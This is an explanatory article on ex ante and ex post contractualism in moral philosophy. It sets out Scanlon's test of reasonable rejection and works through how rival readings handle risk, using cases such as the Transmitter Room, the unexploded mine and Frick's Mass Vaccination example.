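# Ex Ante Contractualism and the Ethics of Imposing Risk

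## Justifying an act to each person, and why risk makes this hard

Ex ante contractualism is a theory in moral philosophy about when people may expose others to risk. It starts from the idea that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, one at a time. When harm is uncertain, the theory holds that this justification should appeal to each person's prospects before anybody knew the outcome (*ex ante* means roughly "from beforehand"). Its rival, ex post contractualism, starts from the same idea but appeals to how people end up. Both descend from the contractualism that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon sketched in a 1982 essay and developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

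Scanlon wanted an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. According to Stepanians, in Stepanians and Frauchiger's *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021), Scanlon thought that utilitarianism conflicted with many firm moral convictions but remained appealing because well-being clearly matters. John Rawls had already offered an alternative for questions of justice, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing who in it they will be. The people in Scanlon's theory, by contrast, know their own circumstances and are motivated by a wish to justify themselves to one another. This knowledge causes a problem in cases of risk, since a person who knows all her circumstances may know that she is the one who will be hurt.

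### The test of reasonable rejection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives Scanlon's formula, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". More loosely, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it.

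To apply the test, we ask what each affected person could object to in a principle that permits the act, and what each could object to in the alternatives. A person's reason for objecting is a *complaint* (some authors say "claim"), and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. Having a complaint does not by itself make rejection reasonable. Suppose Carla would break her wrist under one principle, but someone else would break their back under every alternative. Carla has a complaint, but she could not reasonably reject the principle, because the other person's complaint is stronger. It does not matter whether anyone actually protests, because the test is whether people could reasonably reject the principle. Eccentric tastes carry little weight, because Scanlon asks what people in a given position generally have reason to want.

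Only *personal* reasons count, meaning reasons tied to the well-being, claims or status of particular individuals. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) discusses Scanlon's contrasting example of flooding the Grand Canyon. The canyon's value may be a very serious reason not to flood it, but that reason does not concern what people owe one another, and Scanlon leaves it to morality in a wider sense. Personal reasons are not limited to welfare. Someone who loses out under a racist rule has an objection that someone who loses the same amount in a fair lottery lacks, because the rule also denies her equal standing.

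Under this restriction, nobody can object that total suffering will be greater, because that reason does not belong to any individual. Contractualists instead use *pairwise comparison*, weighing one person's complaint against one other person's, and choose the principle that leaves the strongest complaint as weak as possible.

### Jones and the football viewers

The case that philosophers most often use to show what follows is Scanlon's Transmitter Room, which Steuwer (2021) retells in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Jones works in a television transmitter room. After an accident he is lying on the floor, suffering extremely painful electric shocks, and the only way to help him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes. Millions of people are watching a World Cup match and will be upset. (Other retellings have half an hour and billions of viewers.)

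A utilitarian adds up the losses on each side. Suppose each viewer loses 1 unit of well-being by missing a quarter of an hour of the match, and Jones loses 100,000 through his ordeal. With ten million viewers, interrupting the broadcast causes a hundred times as much loss as it prevents, so the utilitarian would let it continue. Worse shocks would only raise the number of viewers needed to justify this. A contractualist instead compares the strongest individual complaint on each side. Jones's agony outweighs any one viewer's annoyance, so the contractualist would cut the signal, whatever the size of the audience.

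This verdict rests on what Rawls called the *separateness of persons*. One person may sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist for a comfortable year, because the same person has both the pain and the comfort. When one person has the pain and others have the comfort, the person in pain is not compensated in this way. Suikkanen (2004) argues in *What We Owe to Many* that nobody experiences the viewers' combined joy, so nobody can tell Jones how terrible it would be to lose it.

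Most people share the verdict about Jones, but other theories can support it too. In an essay in Stepanians and Frauchiger's collection, Scanlon takes such examples to show, first of all, only that there are moral limits on how people may treat an individual for the sake of good results. A list of individual rights could also set those limits. Scanlon argues for contractualism on the grounds that the list would itself need a justification, and that weighing individuals' reasons provides one.

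The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a harder objection. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain and each of many other people faces 10, and we can spare either Blue or all the others their pain. Most of us would help Blue, in line with pairwise comparison, even if there were enough others that a utilitarian would help them instead. Now suppose everyone faces 100 days, and we can either relieve Blue of all 100 or relieve everyone, including Blue, of 10. Relieving everyone leaves Blue with 90 more days of pain than she need have had, while relieving only Blue leaves each other person with 10 more. Blue has the strongest complaint, so by pairwise comparison we should relieve only her, even if there are a million others. Parfit thought this was clearly false. He concluded that we favour Blue in the first case because she would otherwise be so much worse off than the rest, and not because of a ban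 on adding up different people's harms. The same could be true of Jones. Contractualists can accept the result about Blue, or they can retreat to limited aggregation, which allows harms to be added when each is serious enough compared with the strongest opposing complaint.

### Numbers as a tie-breaker

Pairwise comparison has an implausible implication even when the harms are equal. Five swimmers are on one rock and one is on another, the tide is rising, and the lifeguard can reach only one rock. Each swimmer has the same complaint against being left, that he or she will drown. None of the five can add that four others will drown too, since those deaths don't happen to him or her. So it seems the lifeguard may save either the five or the one.

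Scanlon's reply, adapted from Frances Kamm, lets numbers break the tie without adding claims together. With one swimmer on each rock, the two claims balance. If there is a second swimmer on one of the rocks and the lifeguard still treats the choice as evenly balanced, the second swimmer can object that the decision is the same as it would have been without her. No claim on the other side remains to balance hers, so it decides in favor of saving the two.

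Some critics of this reply hold that the extra claim tips the balance only because it has been combined with the first, which amounts to aggregation. Suikkanen thinks that charge fails but accepts a different one, which goes back to John Taurek's defence of tossing a coin to choose between the rocks. A toss gives all six an even chance, so nobody faces certain death, and the strongest complaint against tossing is weaker than the lone swimmer's complaint against being passed over. This objection assumes that an even chance of drowning grounds a weaker complaint than certain drowning, although somebody drowns either way. Munoz-Dardé adds that reaching the same decision with and without the second swimmer does not show that anyone ignored her. She also reports that Scanlon has since withdrawn the argument. He now supports saving the five on the ground that the number of people with reasons on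 each side can help to settle whether a rejection is *reasonable*, even though no individual can cite that number as a ground for rejecting.

### Chances in place of certainties

All of these cases stipulate exactly who will suffer what, which we seldom know in practice. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, cites Barbara Fried's remark that no conduct is certain beforehand to harm anyone, since even a person who aims a gun at your head and pulls the trigger may have forgotten to load it. A theory that covered only acts certain to cause harm would therefore apply to almost no acts.

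Suppose contractualism does apply to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits all his life from his own and other people's driving. One morning, while he is walking his dog, a careful, sober driver accidentally kills him through no one's fault. Bob's loss is far greater than the inconvenience a ban on cars would cause any one person. If we compare complaints this way, he can reasonably reject any principle that permits driving. The same reasoning would rule out nearly every useful activity, since in a large enough population almost anything will eventually kill somebody.

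The opposite policy is to disregard any risk that is small enough for each person. Suppose a factory's emissions give each of ten million neighbours an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. No neighbour has much to complain of individually, but on average ten will die, and the chance that none will is roughly 1 in 22,000. A rule that let the factory ignore the risk because each person's share is tiny would permit emissions that are almost certain to kill someone, even if chimney filters cost next to nothing. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma: objections based on actual outcomes make most public policy hard to justify, while objections based only on expected outcomes make it unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

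A numerical example helps state the two readings exactly. Steuwer uses a coin toss that benefits one of two people and harms the other; the story and figures here are added for illustration. Ann and Ben have the same illness, and their clinic has one full dose of the drug. On a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health), half a dose each would leave both at 6. The whole dose would bring one of them to 10 and leave the other, untreated, at 4. The doctor can split the dose or toss a fair coin to decide who gets all of it.

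A person's *expected utility* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes for that person, each multiplied by its probability. The toss gives Ann and Ben each an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, while splitting gives each of them 6.

On the *ex ante* reading, a person's complaint against a risk is their complaint against the harm, discounted by how unlikely they are to suffer it. If we measure harm as distance below full health, the toss gives Ann a 50% chance of a harm of 6, so her complaint against it is 3. Splitting is sure to leave her with a harm of 4, so her complaint against that is 4. Ben's complaints are the same, so on this reading the doctor should toss.

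The *ex post* reading measures complaints by how people will fare in the outcome, even if nobody yet knows who will fare badly. The doctor knows beforehand that the toss will leave one patient at 4, with a complaint of 6, and that splitting the dose would leave nobody with a complaint above 4, so on this reading she should split it.

The disagreement depends partly on how one measures a complaint. Suppose we measure it by comparing what a person gets with what they would have had under the other option. The loser of the toss then loses 2, while the person who would have won loses 4 if the two split, so the ex post reading also favours the toss. On this measure, the two readings always agree about an even toss between two people. They can disagree at long odds, when nearly everybody gains a little and a very few lose a great deal.

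"Probability" can also mean two different things. If the coin is still in the air and its fall is a matter of real chance, one-half is an *objective* probability, a fact about the world. Suppose instead that a nurse tossed the coin an hour ago and covered it without looking. One-half is still the right degree of confidence for the doctor to have, but only because she doesn't know how the coin landed. This is an *epistemic* probability, and the objective probability that Ann gets the dose is already 1 or 0. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist, and notes that Johann Frick, whose version of ex ante contractualism is his main target, uses epistemic probability throughout. Steuwer builds his own version on objective probability. When the coin has landed but is still covered, the patient who has lost the toss has half a complaint on Frick's approach and a whole one on Steuwer's.

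## Complaints measured by how people end up

Scanlon began as an ex post contractualist. Barbara Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015) traces this position to his 1982 essay, where he considered a principle that a self-interested person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone. He denied that everyone must therefore accept it. Some people, whom he called the Losers, might fare extremely badly under it, while nobody would fare nearly so badly under an alternative. The Losers would then seem to have a reasonable complaint, even though their odds had been good.

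In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon wrote that people may object to the burdens of a principle "without discounting them by the probability" that anyone will bear them. One of his reasons was that some rules seem wrong even though they are in everyone's interest beforehand, such as a rule that conscripts a few randomly chosen people into painful medical experiments.

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, asks us to imagine several worlds that are alike except that people in each have adopted a different principle. They therefore act differently, and their lives go differently. Each person may then object to the principle of her own world because of the burdens it has caused her. Scanlon used the word "generic" for reasons that anyone in a given position would have, and some readers took this as a move towards the ex ante view. Fried instead thinks he wanted to spare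 contractualists the impossible job of finding out what every affected person prefers.

In the year Scanlon's book came out, Sophia Reibetanz described a case that ex post contractualists still use. Just after a war, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine. They work far apart, so the mine will injure only the one who hits it, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can work the device that finds and removes mines, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so you know that going out will give you pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

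Suppose the pneumonia scores 1 and the injury 10. If each labourer must discount the injury by his 1% chance of suffering it, his complaint is 0.1, which is weaker than yours, so you may stay in bed. Reibetanz thought this was wrong. We know from the start that one of the labourers will be injured, but not which one. Since it doesn't matter morally who he is, not knowing this is no reason to reduce his complaint. It stays at 10, so you have to go out.

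### Why flying seems to be forbidden

Bob, the dog walker whom a careful driver killed, could reject driving by the same reasoning. The same goes for flying. If airlines fly for long enough, a crash or falling debris will kill somebody on the ground. Suppose, for illustration, that this bystander loses 100 by dying, while under a ban the keenest traveller would lose 5 and a pilot who had to find another career would lose 20. The strongest complaint against flying is 100 and the strongest against the ban is 20, so the ex post contractualist must ban flying.

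The number of passengers does not affect this result. The low probability that any one person on the ground will be hit does not affect it either, because the complaint belongs to the person who *is* hit. Making planes ten times safer would not change the result unless it meant that nobody ever died.

In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, Aaron James doubts that the burden of living under so many prohibitions could outweigh the bystander's complaint. People can object to having to gather information about every risk and give up valuable opportunities as a result. But on the ex post reading, their objection is only one more complaint to weigh against a premature death, and the death will outweigh it.

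Fried imagines a city considering whether to build a sports stadium. Each year 100,000 people would attend and get $100 worth of enjoyment apiece, or $10 million in total. If the city spends $1 million on protecting passers-by during construction, it can expect four of them to die. If it spends $10 million, it can expect two deaths, and if it spends $50 billion, it can expect one. No amount of spending would reduce the expected deaths to zero. An ex post contractualist must therefore reject the stadium however much the city spends on safety, and must reject most roads and bridges by the same argument.

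Vaccination needs more care, because diseases kill people too. Fried mentions a flu vaccine that kills one person in a million, so inoculating ten million people will kill about ten. If the flu would also have killed some of the ten million, people on both sides have a complaint against dying, and the complaints balance. The ex post view faces a problem when the disease cripples or blinds but does not kill. One person's complaint against a fatal reaction then outweighs any one child's complaint against blindness, however many children the vaccine would protect. Yet, as Suikkanen remarks, immunising children against serious non-fatal diseases seems acceptable even when a few will die from the vaccine.

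A defender might try to turn the other cases into ties as well. A ban on flying could push travellers onto the roads, where some of them would die. Scanlon's tie-breaker would then favour the option with fewer deaths, probably flying. Fried replies that if we ignore probabilities, almost every choice becomes a tie, because almost every option could end in somebody's death. Contractualists would then be aggregating in two steps, first declaring a tie and then comparing the number of deaths. If they use probabilities to separate the real ties from the remote ones, they no longer need the tie-breaker.

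Scanlon saw the difficulty in 1998. He would interrupt the broadcast to rescue Jones, yet he would let a company build new transmission towers even though some of the workers would predictably suffer as badly as Jones. He thought a ban on such projects would be "too confining" and asked only that the builders take reasonable precautions. But many people share this complaint, each only to a modest degree, so under pairwise comparison it cannot outweigh one worker's agony.

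### Ashford on demands, Fried on gridlock

Some philosophers think these results count against contractualism as a whole. Many people had turned to it because utilitarianism seems to ask too much, for example that the well-off give away most of what they have. Elizabeth Ashford argued in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (2003) that, in the world as it is, contractualists' duties to help people in need are not significantly lighter. A starving person has a stronger complaint than someone who would have to give up most of her income and a lot of her spare time to help.

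Ashford then argued that utilitarianism would be much less demanding in a better world, but that contractualism would remain extremely demanding in any state of the world that people could bring about in practice. The problem of risk explains how that could be so. Even a rich and fair society would have aeroplanes and building sites that occasionally killed people, and each victim could reject the principle permitting the activity that killed them. James reports that Ashford took this as support for utilitarianism, since a utilitarian can at least allow people to fly.

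The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that derives from Ashford's article. Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life, lives under a flight path and is killed by debris from a plane. Since he never gained anything from air travel, his case against it looks especially strong. On the ex post reading, though, a frequent flyer killed by the same debris could also reject air travel, because her holidays don't make up for the decades she has lost.

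Fried, who first published her argument in 2012, agrees that the ex post reading rules out nearly everything. She uses the philosopher John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for a situation in which somebody can veto almost any act. She imagines each person "peeking ahead" to see how she will fare under a principle. Hardly anyone who foresaw her own death under a principle would accept it so that other people could have a new bridge or avoid chicken pox.

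Fried argues that contractualists who solve this problem by forbidding peeking lose what made their theory distinctive. Suppose people know their own circumstances and preferences but not how things will turn out for them, and a risky activity offers everyone roughly the same chances of gain and loss. Each person will then want the principle that gives her the best expected result, which will be roughly the principle that gives the best result in total. Like James, Fried concludes that contractualists must either forbid nearly everything or add up costs and benefits. She allows one exception, for people like Jeb or the poor neighbours of a toxic dump, who can see beforehand that they will get more of the risk than of the benefit. She thinks contractualists could reasonably give such people a special say, and that this would differ from plain aggregation, but she expects most contractualists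 to withdraw it when the social costs become large.

Fried thinks contractualists adopted the ex post reading because they took it to follow from two things they rightly cared about, that only individuals' reasons should count and that people should know who they are when they judge a principle. She argues that it follows from neither. Suppose Jane agrees, before any emergency, that a lifeguard should save five swimmers rather than one. When she turns out to be the one, alone on a rock, she wants to take it back. She is the same person both times, and each judgment rests on her own reasons. To decide which judgment matters, contractualists need a further argument about when to ask her.

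This weakens one common argument for the ex post view, but it does not show that we should assess complaints before the outcome is known. A defender can reply that the rest of us owe a justification to the person a principle ends up harming, and that she has to bear the actual outcome, which may be death, rather than the odds she faced.

### Reibetanz's restriction to certain harm

Reibetanz limited her argument about the mine to cases where we know in advance that somebody will be harmed, and in those cases she gave a complaint its full strength. When we don't know whether anybody will be harmed, she let each person discount the harm by its probability. Someone can therefore drive carefully to the shops, since they will almost certainly hurt nobody.

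Under Reibetanz's rule, very small changes in what we know make an enormous difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the mine is a dud. It is no longer certain that anyone will be hurt, so each labourer must discount his complaint by his chance of injury, which is 0.99 × 1/100. His complaint drops from 10 to 0.099. Your complaint about pneumonia is still 1, so you may now stay in bed, even though the field is almost exactly as dangerous as before. The factory in the last section raises the same problem. Its emissions were almost certain to kill someone, but not quite, and on a strict reading of the rule that slight uncertainty lets the owner treat each neighbour's complaint as negligible.

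The natural repair is to treat a nearly certain harm as certain. Rüger does this with Frick's case of a vaccine that is given to a million children and fails one in a thousand. He calls it "statistically certain" that at least one child will die, and thinks an ex post contractualist needs to know nothing more. Fried objects that nearly every activity is statistically certain to kill someone if we count enough instances of it. The probability of a death depends on whether we consider one ambulance journey, one town's ambulances, or every ambulance in the United States over many years. Reibetanz's view makes it hard to consider only the single journey, because she held that a person's complaint against a principle should reflect the effects of its general acceptance over that person's whole lifetime. General acceptance of driving certainly kills people over that length of time.

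The philosopher James Lenman suggested that one driver may impose a minuscule risk, while a government that sets speed limits for a very large population must meet a stricter standard, since it is an actuarial certainty that somebody will be harmed. Fried finds this incoherent because, for the same driving on the same street, it might allow 40 miles an hour when we ask what a driver owes to others and only 25 when we ask what the law should require. Aaron James partly defends the distinction. The risk on one trip to the shops may be too small for a driver to take into account, while a regulator can see the pattern across thousands of trips and act on it. He seems right about who should do the calculating, but this doesn't help the ex post contractualist much, because the regulator, who can see that people will die at any speed, would still have to forbid driving altogether.

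If contractualists hold to the strict version anyway, they avoid gridlock. But hardly any real act is certain to do harm, so they leave nearly all real decisions to aggregation. They would keep only cases like runaway trolleys and trapped technicians, and Fried calls this remnant a "luxury concession" to our intuitions against aggregation.

### Holm on wrong acts and wrong decisions

The ex post view also makes an act's wrongness depend on its consequences, because complaints depend on how people actually fare. Fried presents this as a paradox in her later chapter *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*. Two people drive home equally carefully, and a child runs out in front of one of them. On this view, it seems that only that driver has done wrong. Neither driver could have known this beforehand, so the theory gives them no guidance.

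Sune Holm, whom Suikkanen lists among the defenders of ex post contractualism, answered such criticisms in 2018 by separating what makes an act wrong from how we know that it is wrong. Suppose a health service can choose between a safe vaccine that leaves every child with a limp and a risky one that is bound to kill somebody. On Holm's account, giving the risky vaccine is wrong because it will kill somebody. Our knowledge of that fact is why we should decide against the vaccine, but it isn't what makes giving it wrong. Michael Otsuka, another defender of the ex post view, thinks the act is wrong because of the *probability* that someone will be killed, which ties its wrongness more closely to what the agent can know.

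The separation lets Holm resist an argument that critics draw from one-person cases. They say that if a risky drug is the sensible bet for a patient, she has no complaint when she turns out to be unlucky. Holm replies that this follows only if we measure her complaint by her chances beforehand, which is the point in dispute. It may be sensible to give her the drug, and she may still have a full-strength complaint if it kills her.

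Holm's distinction makes the ex post view more coherent, but it doesn't tell us what to do when we are unsure whether anyone will be harmed. If the facts make an act wrong and we don't know the facts, we need some rule for acting on our best guess, and a rule that weighed each possible wrong by its probability would reintroduce discounting when we decide. The distinction also doesn't make aviation permissible. We are practically sure that planes will kill somebody on the ground, so on the ex post view both the act and the decision are wrong. Holm treats that as a separate problem and claims only that the ex post view remains tenable. He also accepts an implication that many people would reject. He suspects that ex post contractualists will not share the intuition that it is fine to inoculate children against a non-fatal disease when some of them are sure to die of the inoculation.

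Perhaps people who are harmed could be compensated afterwards. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what contractualists owe to people who, through no fault of their own, foreseeably suffer severe harm from risky but very beneficial activities. A promise of compensation weakens the complaint of someone who breaks a leg, but it does much less to weaken the complaint of someone who dies, and death is the harm that produced the gridlock.

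### Scanlon changes his mind

Scanlon gave up the ex post reading in his *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), during a dispute about responsibility. In one of his examples, a city has to remove hazardous waste, which will release enough chemicals to damage the lungs of anyone who comes near. The officials warn everybody to stay indoors. Scanlon held that if they have done enough to put people in a position to avoid the danger, a resident who ignores the warnings and is hurt has no complaint against them, because people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. He called this the value of choice.

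Alex Voorhoeve had objected to this account with his own example, and Zofia Stemplowska had responded on Scanlon's behalf. Scanlon thought the problem was how contractualists take account of risk, not the value of choice. The waste example illustrates how the two can become entangled. Warnings greatly reduce a typical resident's chance of injury, but an ex post contractualist ignores that reduction and starts from the full complaint of whoever ends up injured. According to Rüger, Scanlon credited an early version of Johann Frick's paper with changing his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most contractualists now prefer an ex ante view or a mixture of ex ante and ex post views.

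Moving to the ex ante view means Scanlon no longer has to forbid air travel. But he cannot account for the complaint of his own Losers, who in 1982 could object to how they ended up even though the gamble had been a good one for them. Unless he adds something to the ex ante view, each labourer's complaint about the minefield also goes back to 0.1, so you may stay in bed.

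## Complaints measured by each person's prospects

Suikkanen counts Rahul Kumar, Aaron James and, since 2013, Scanlon among the defenders of ex ante contractualism. Its critics usually discuss the version that Frick developed in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Ex ante and ex post contractualists both look for the principle "most acceptable to the person to whom it is least acceptable", in a phrase of Kumar's that Rüger quotes, but they disagree about when that person should assess the principle.

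James thinks it matters what the agent could have known at the time. He writes in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that an ex ante contractualist must therefore deny moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how wrongly someone has acted. Neither of the two careful drivers acted wrongly, even though one hit a child, because both imposed the same small risk. If both had been drunk, both would have acted wrongly, including the one who hit nobody. James adds that an ex ante contractualist can still treat the injured child as the person the drunk driver wronged. The child's objection is that the driver could have known that someone in that situation would probably get hurt.

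### The discounting rule

To apply the ex ante view, we multiply each harm that an option might cause a person by that person's chance of suffering it, then add up the results. Suikkanen calls the total a "burdensomeness expectation". A person can reasonably reject a principle that gives them a high total if some alternative gives nobody a total as high. Each total includes only one person's possible harms, so it doesn't break the contractualist ban on adding up the losses of different people.

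This rule removes the gridlock. Suppose again that a bystander loses 100 by dying and that the keenest traveller would lose 5 if flying were banned. If debris has a one-in-a-million chance of killing any particular person on the ground, each such person has a complaint of 100 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001 against flying. That is far below the traveller's 5, so planes may fly. Jeb, the Amish farmer who gets nothing from air travel, has the same small complaint, even after debris kills him. James adds that the burdens of taking precautions now count for more, since they need to outweigh only a small risk of death rather than a death.

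Frick's proportional rule does less well with Reibetanz's unexploded mine. Each labourer's complaint shrinks to 0.1 and yours against catching pneumonia is 1, so under that rule alone you may stay in bed. James avoids this result by not multiplying harms by their probabilities. He treats the case as an easy rescue, in which each worker runs a substantial risk of death (Reibetanz spoke only of serious injury) and the rescuer will merely fall ill. That fits most people's judgement about the mine. But James, unlike Frick, then needs some way to tell a substantial risk from a negligible one, and it is hard to see why the line should fall at any particular point between one in a hundred and one in a million.

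### Mass Vaccination

Frick compares the two readings using an example in which a virus will kill a million young children if we do nothing. We can produce only one kind of vaccine, and every child will receive it.

- Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child's life, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed. Otherwise it does nothing and the child dies. One child's result has no bearing on another's.
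- Vaccine 3 is certain to leave 999,000 children unharmed and certain to fail the other 1,000, who have an unusual genotype. We know who they are.

Frick calls the children who would die under Vaccine 2 *luckless*, and those who would die under Vaccine 3 *doomed*. Rüger adds a scale on which full health scores 10, life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0. If we measure complaints by how far a child falls short of full health, we get these figures.

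| | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 2 (any child) | 2 (any child) |
| Vaccine 2 | 0.01 (any child) | 10 (a luckless child) |
| Vaccine 3 | 10 (a doomed child) | 10 (a doomed child) |

An ex ante contractualist prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. An ex post contractualist ranks Vaccine 1 first and is probably indifferent between the other two, since we expect a thousand deaths under either.

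The ranking does not depend on measuring complaints from full health. Rüger points out that a doomed child who would otherwise have received Vaccine 1 loses only a life with one paralysed leg, a loss of 8 rather than 10. But no other child loses more than 2 by receiving Vaccine 1, so Vaccine 1 still ranks above Vaccine 3.

Frick thinks the ex post contractualist is wrong to reject Vaccine 2 and to treat it as no better than Vaccine 3. With Vaccine 2, "we know that someone will die", but with Vaccine 3, "there is someone whom we know will die". The parents of a child doomed under Vaccine 3 could complain that we gave their child no chance, but the parents of a child who dies under Vaccine 2 could not, since their child had the same excellent chance as everyone else's. Rüger doubts that this difference matters as much as Frick thinks, and argues this using cases in which some children are doomed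 but nobody can identify them.

### From one child to a million

An ex post contractualist can deny that Vaccine 2 is the right choice, so Frick needs an argument for choosing it. His main argument starts from a case with only one patient, and we can set it out in four steps.

1. If Ann were the only child with the virus, we should give her Vaccine 2, because it would be better for her.
2. Each of the million children faces the same possible outcomes, at the same odds, as Ann would face alone.
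3. So Vaccine 2 is better for each child, considered alone.
4. If we do what is best for each child, given what we know, we can justify our act to each child. So we should choose Vaccine 2.

Rüger's figures support the claim about Ann. Vaccine 1 would certainly give her a utility of 8, while Vaccine 2 has an expected utility for her of 999/1,000 × 10 + 1/1,000 × 0 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same holds for each of the other 999,999 children. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can tell each child, whatever happens, that "we did what was in your own best interest", which we could not tell anybody if we chose Vaccine 1. Rüger finds this argument "very seductive", though he goes on to reject it.

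If the argument works, it supports the *ex ante Pareto principle*, under which we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any other option does. The principle covers only cases in which the same option is best for everyone's prospects. In other cases, which Frick calls "competitive ex ante", the contractualist goes back to comparing discounted complaints in pairs.

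The argument also creates a problem for Frick's opponents. Suppose a child, Clara, is the only patient and receives Vaccine 2. Frick thinks she has no complaint even if she is unlucky, because the gamble was sensible. An ex post contractualist who agrees must explain why she would have a complaint if 999,999 other children had taken the same gamble. As Suikkanen reports, Frick thinks his opponents rely on the idea that the certainty that someone would die strengthens her complaint. But that certainty is a fact about the group, and contractualists count only reasons that belong to individuals. Sune Holm avoids this problem by holding that Clara has a complaint even when she is the only patient.

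### Is the gamble good for one child?

Vaccine 2 is better for Ann as long as life with one paralysed leg scores below 9.99, so the claim about her does not depend on the exact figure of 8. Frick himself claims only that escaping paralysis is worth a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, which few people would dispute.

The score of 8 for life with a paralysed leg does matter if we change the odds. With that score, Vaccine 2 stays better for each child until its failure rate reaches 20%. At a failure rate of 19%, every child's expected utility is 8.1, so an ex ante contractualist should choose Vaccine 2 and expect 190,000 children to die so that the rest can walk normally. Many people would call this a disaster, but it may show only that 8 is the wrong score. Decision theorists usually define utilities by the gambles that a well-informed person would accept. A score of 8 therefore means that a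 good parent would be indifferent between certain paralysis and a 20% chance of death. Anyone who thinks a good parent would refuse that gamble should score paralysis higher, which lowers the highest failure rate that Frick must accept.

Even parents who agree on the scores may differ over how cautious to be. Tobey Scharding objects in *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) that the ex ante approach does not account for people's different attitudes to risk, so some people could reasonably reject its thresholds. The objection draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that rational people may give extra weight to the worse possibilities. In her theory, each person has a *risk function*, which converts the probability of doing better into the weight that person gives it.

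Suppose, for illustration, that a cautious parent weights the good outcome by the square of its probability. In Mass Vaccination this changes almost nothing. The weight on survival falls from 0.999 to 0.998, each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, and the complaint against Vaccine 1 is still 2. But if Vaccine 2 fails one child in eight, a parent who follows expected utility gives death a weight of 0.125, so the child's complaint is 1.25 and the parent accepts the vaccine. The cautious parent gives death a weight of 1 − 0.875² = 0.234, so the complaint is 2.34 and the parent refuses, although the two parents agree on all the facts and on how bad each outcome would be.

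Scharding's proposal adjusts for people's risk preferences by averaging them across the population, but the average may not be anybody's own attitude. If half the parents are of each type and we average their two weights, the average complaint is about 1.8, so we should go ahead with the risky vaccine. However, half the children still have a complaint of 2.34 by their own parents' weighting, and contractualists do not normally let other people's weaker complaints offset a strong one. If we stick to pairwise comparison instead, the most cautious reasonable attitude will set the discount, and that attitude could be very cautious. Somebody who considers only the worst possible outcome does not discount at all, and arrives at the same complaint of 10 against Vaccine 2 as an ex post contractualist.

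A contractualist could avoid this by assuming the same attitude to risk for everybody. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) considers this option, along with deferring to the attitudes of the people we choose for and adopting any rationally permissible attitude. Mogensen (2024) reports that Buchak thinks we should by default be highly risk-avoidant when we choose for others. The conclusion in Frick's original example holds even if we are quite risk-avoidant, because the chance of failure is so small, but it may not hold in cases where risk and benefit are more closely balanced.

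### Deciding as we would with full information

In his last step, Frick infers what we can justify to each child from what is best for each child, given what we know. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, attack this kind of reasoning with an example of two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can make either of two medicines and must give the same one to both boys. The safe medicine will leave both boys with a considerable impairment, which scores 0.8 on a scale where full sight scores 1. The risky medicine will give one boy full sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, which scores 0.65. Each boy has an even chance of getting full sight.

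The risky medicine gives each boy an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825, so under the ex ante Pareto principle Teresa should choose it. But suppose she knew that Adam would be lucky. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she rightly cares about reducing inequality as well as about how well off people are, so she would choose the safe medicine, because raising Bill from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more than raising Adam from 0.8 to 1. If she knew that Bill would be lucky, she would choose the safe medicine for Adam's sake. Since she would choose it whichever boy she learned would be lucky, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. Their *Principle of Full Information* holds that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way however the facts turned out, you should rank them that way already.

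Teresa might want to tell the boy who loses that she did the best she could for him, given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply by imagining that each boy has a guardian who cares only about him. If the guardians know no more than Teresa does, both will ask for the risky medicine, but they agree only because they are ignorant. A better-informed guardian would be a better one, and fully informed guardians would disagree, one wanting the risky medicine and the other the safe one. Teresa cannot consult such guardians, but she can work out that they would disagree.

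This also gives an ex post contractualist something to say about Clara. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the safe one if she knew he would not. Since neither medicine is best whether or not he is lucky, the Principle of Full Information does not settle her choice, and she may reasonably go by Adam's expected utility. If Bill is also a patient, she knows beforehand that one boy will end up worse off than he had to be so that the other can be better off still. The two cases can therefore differ without anyone's complaint gaining strength from someone else's fate.

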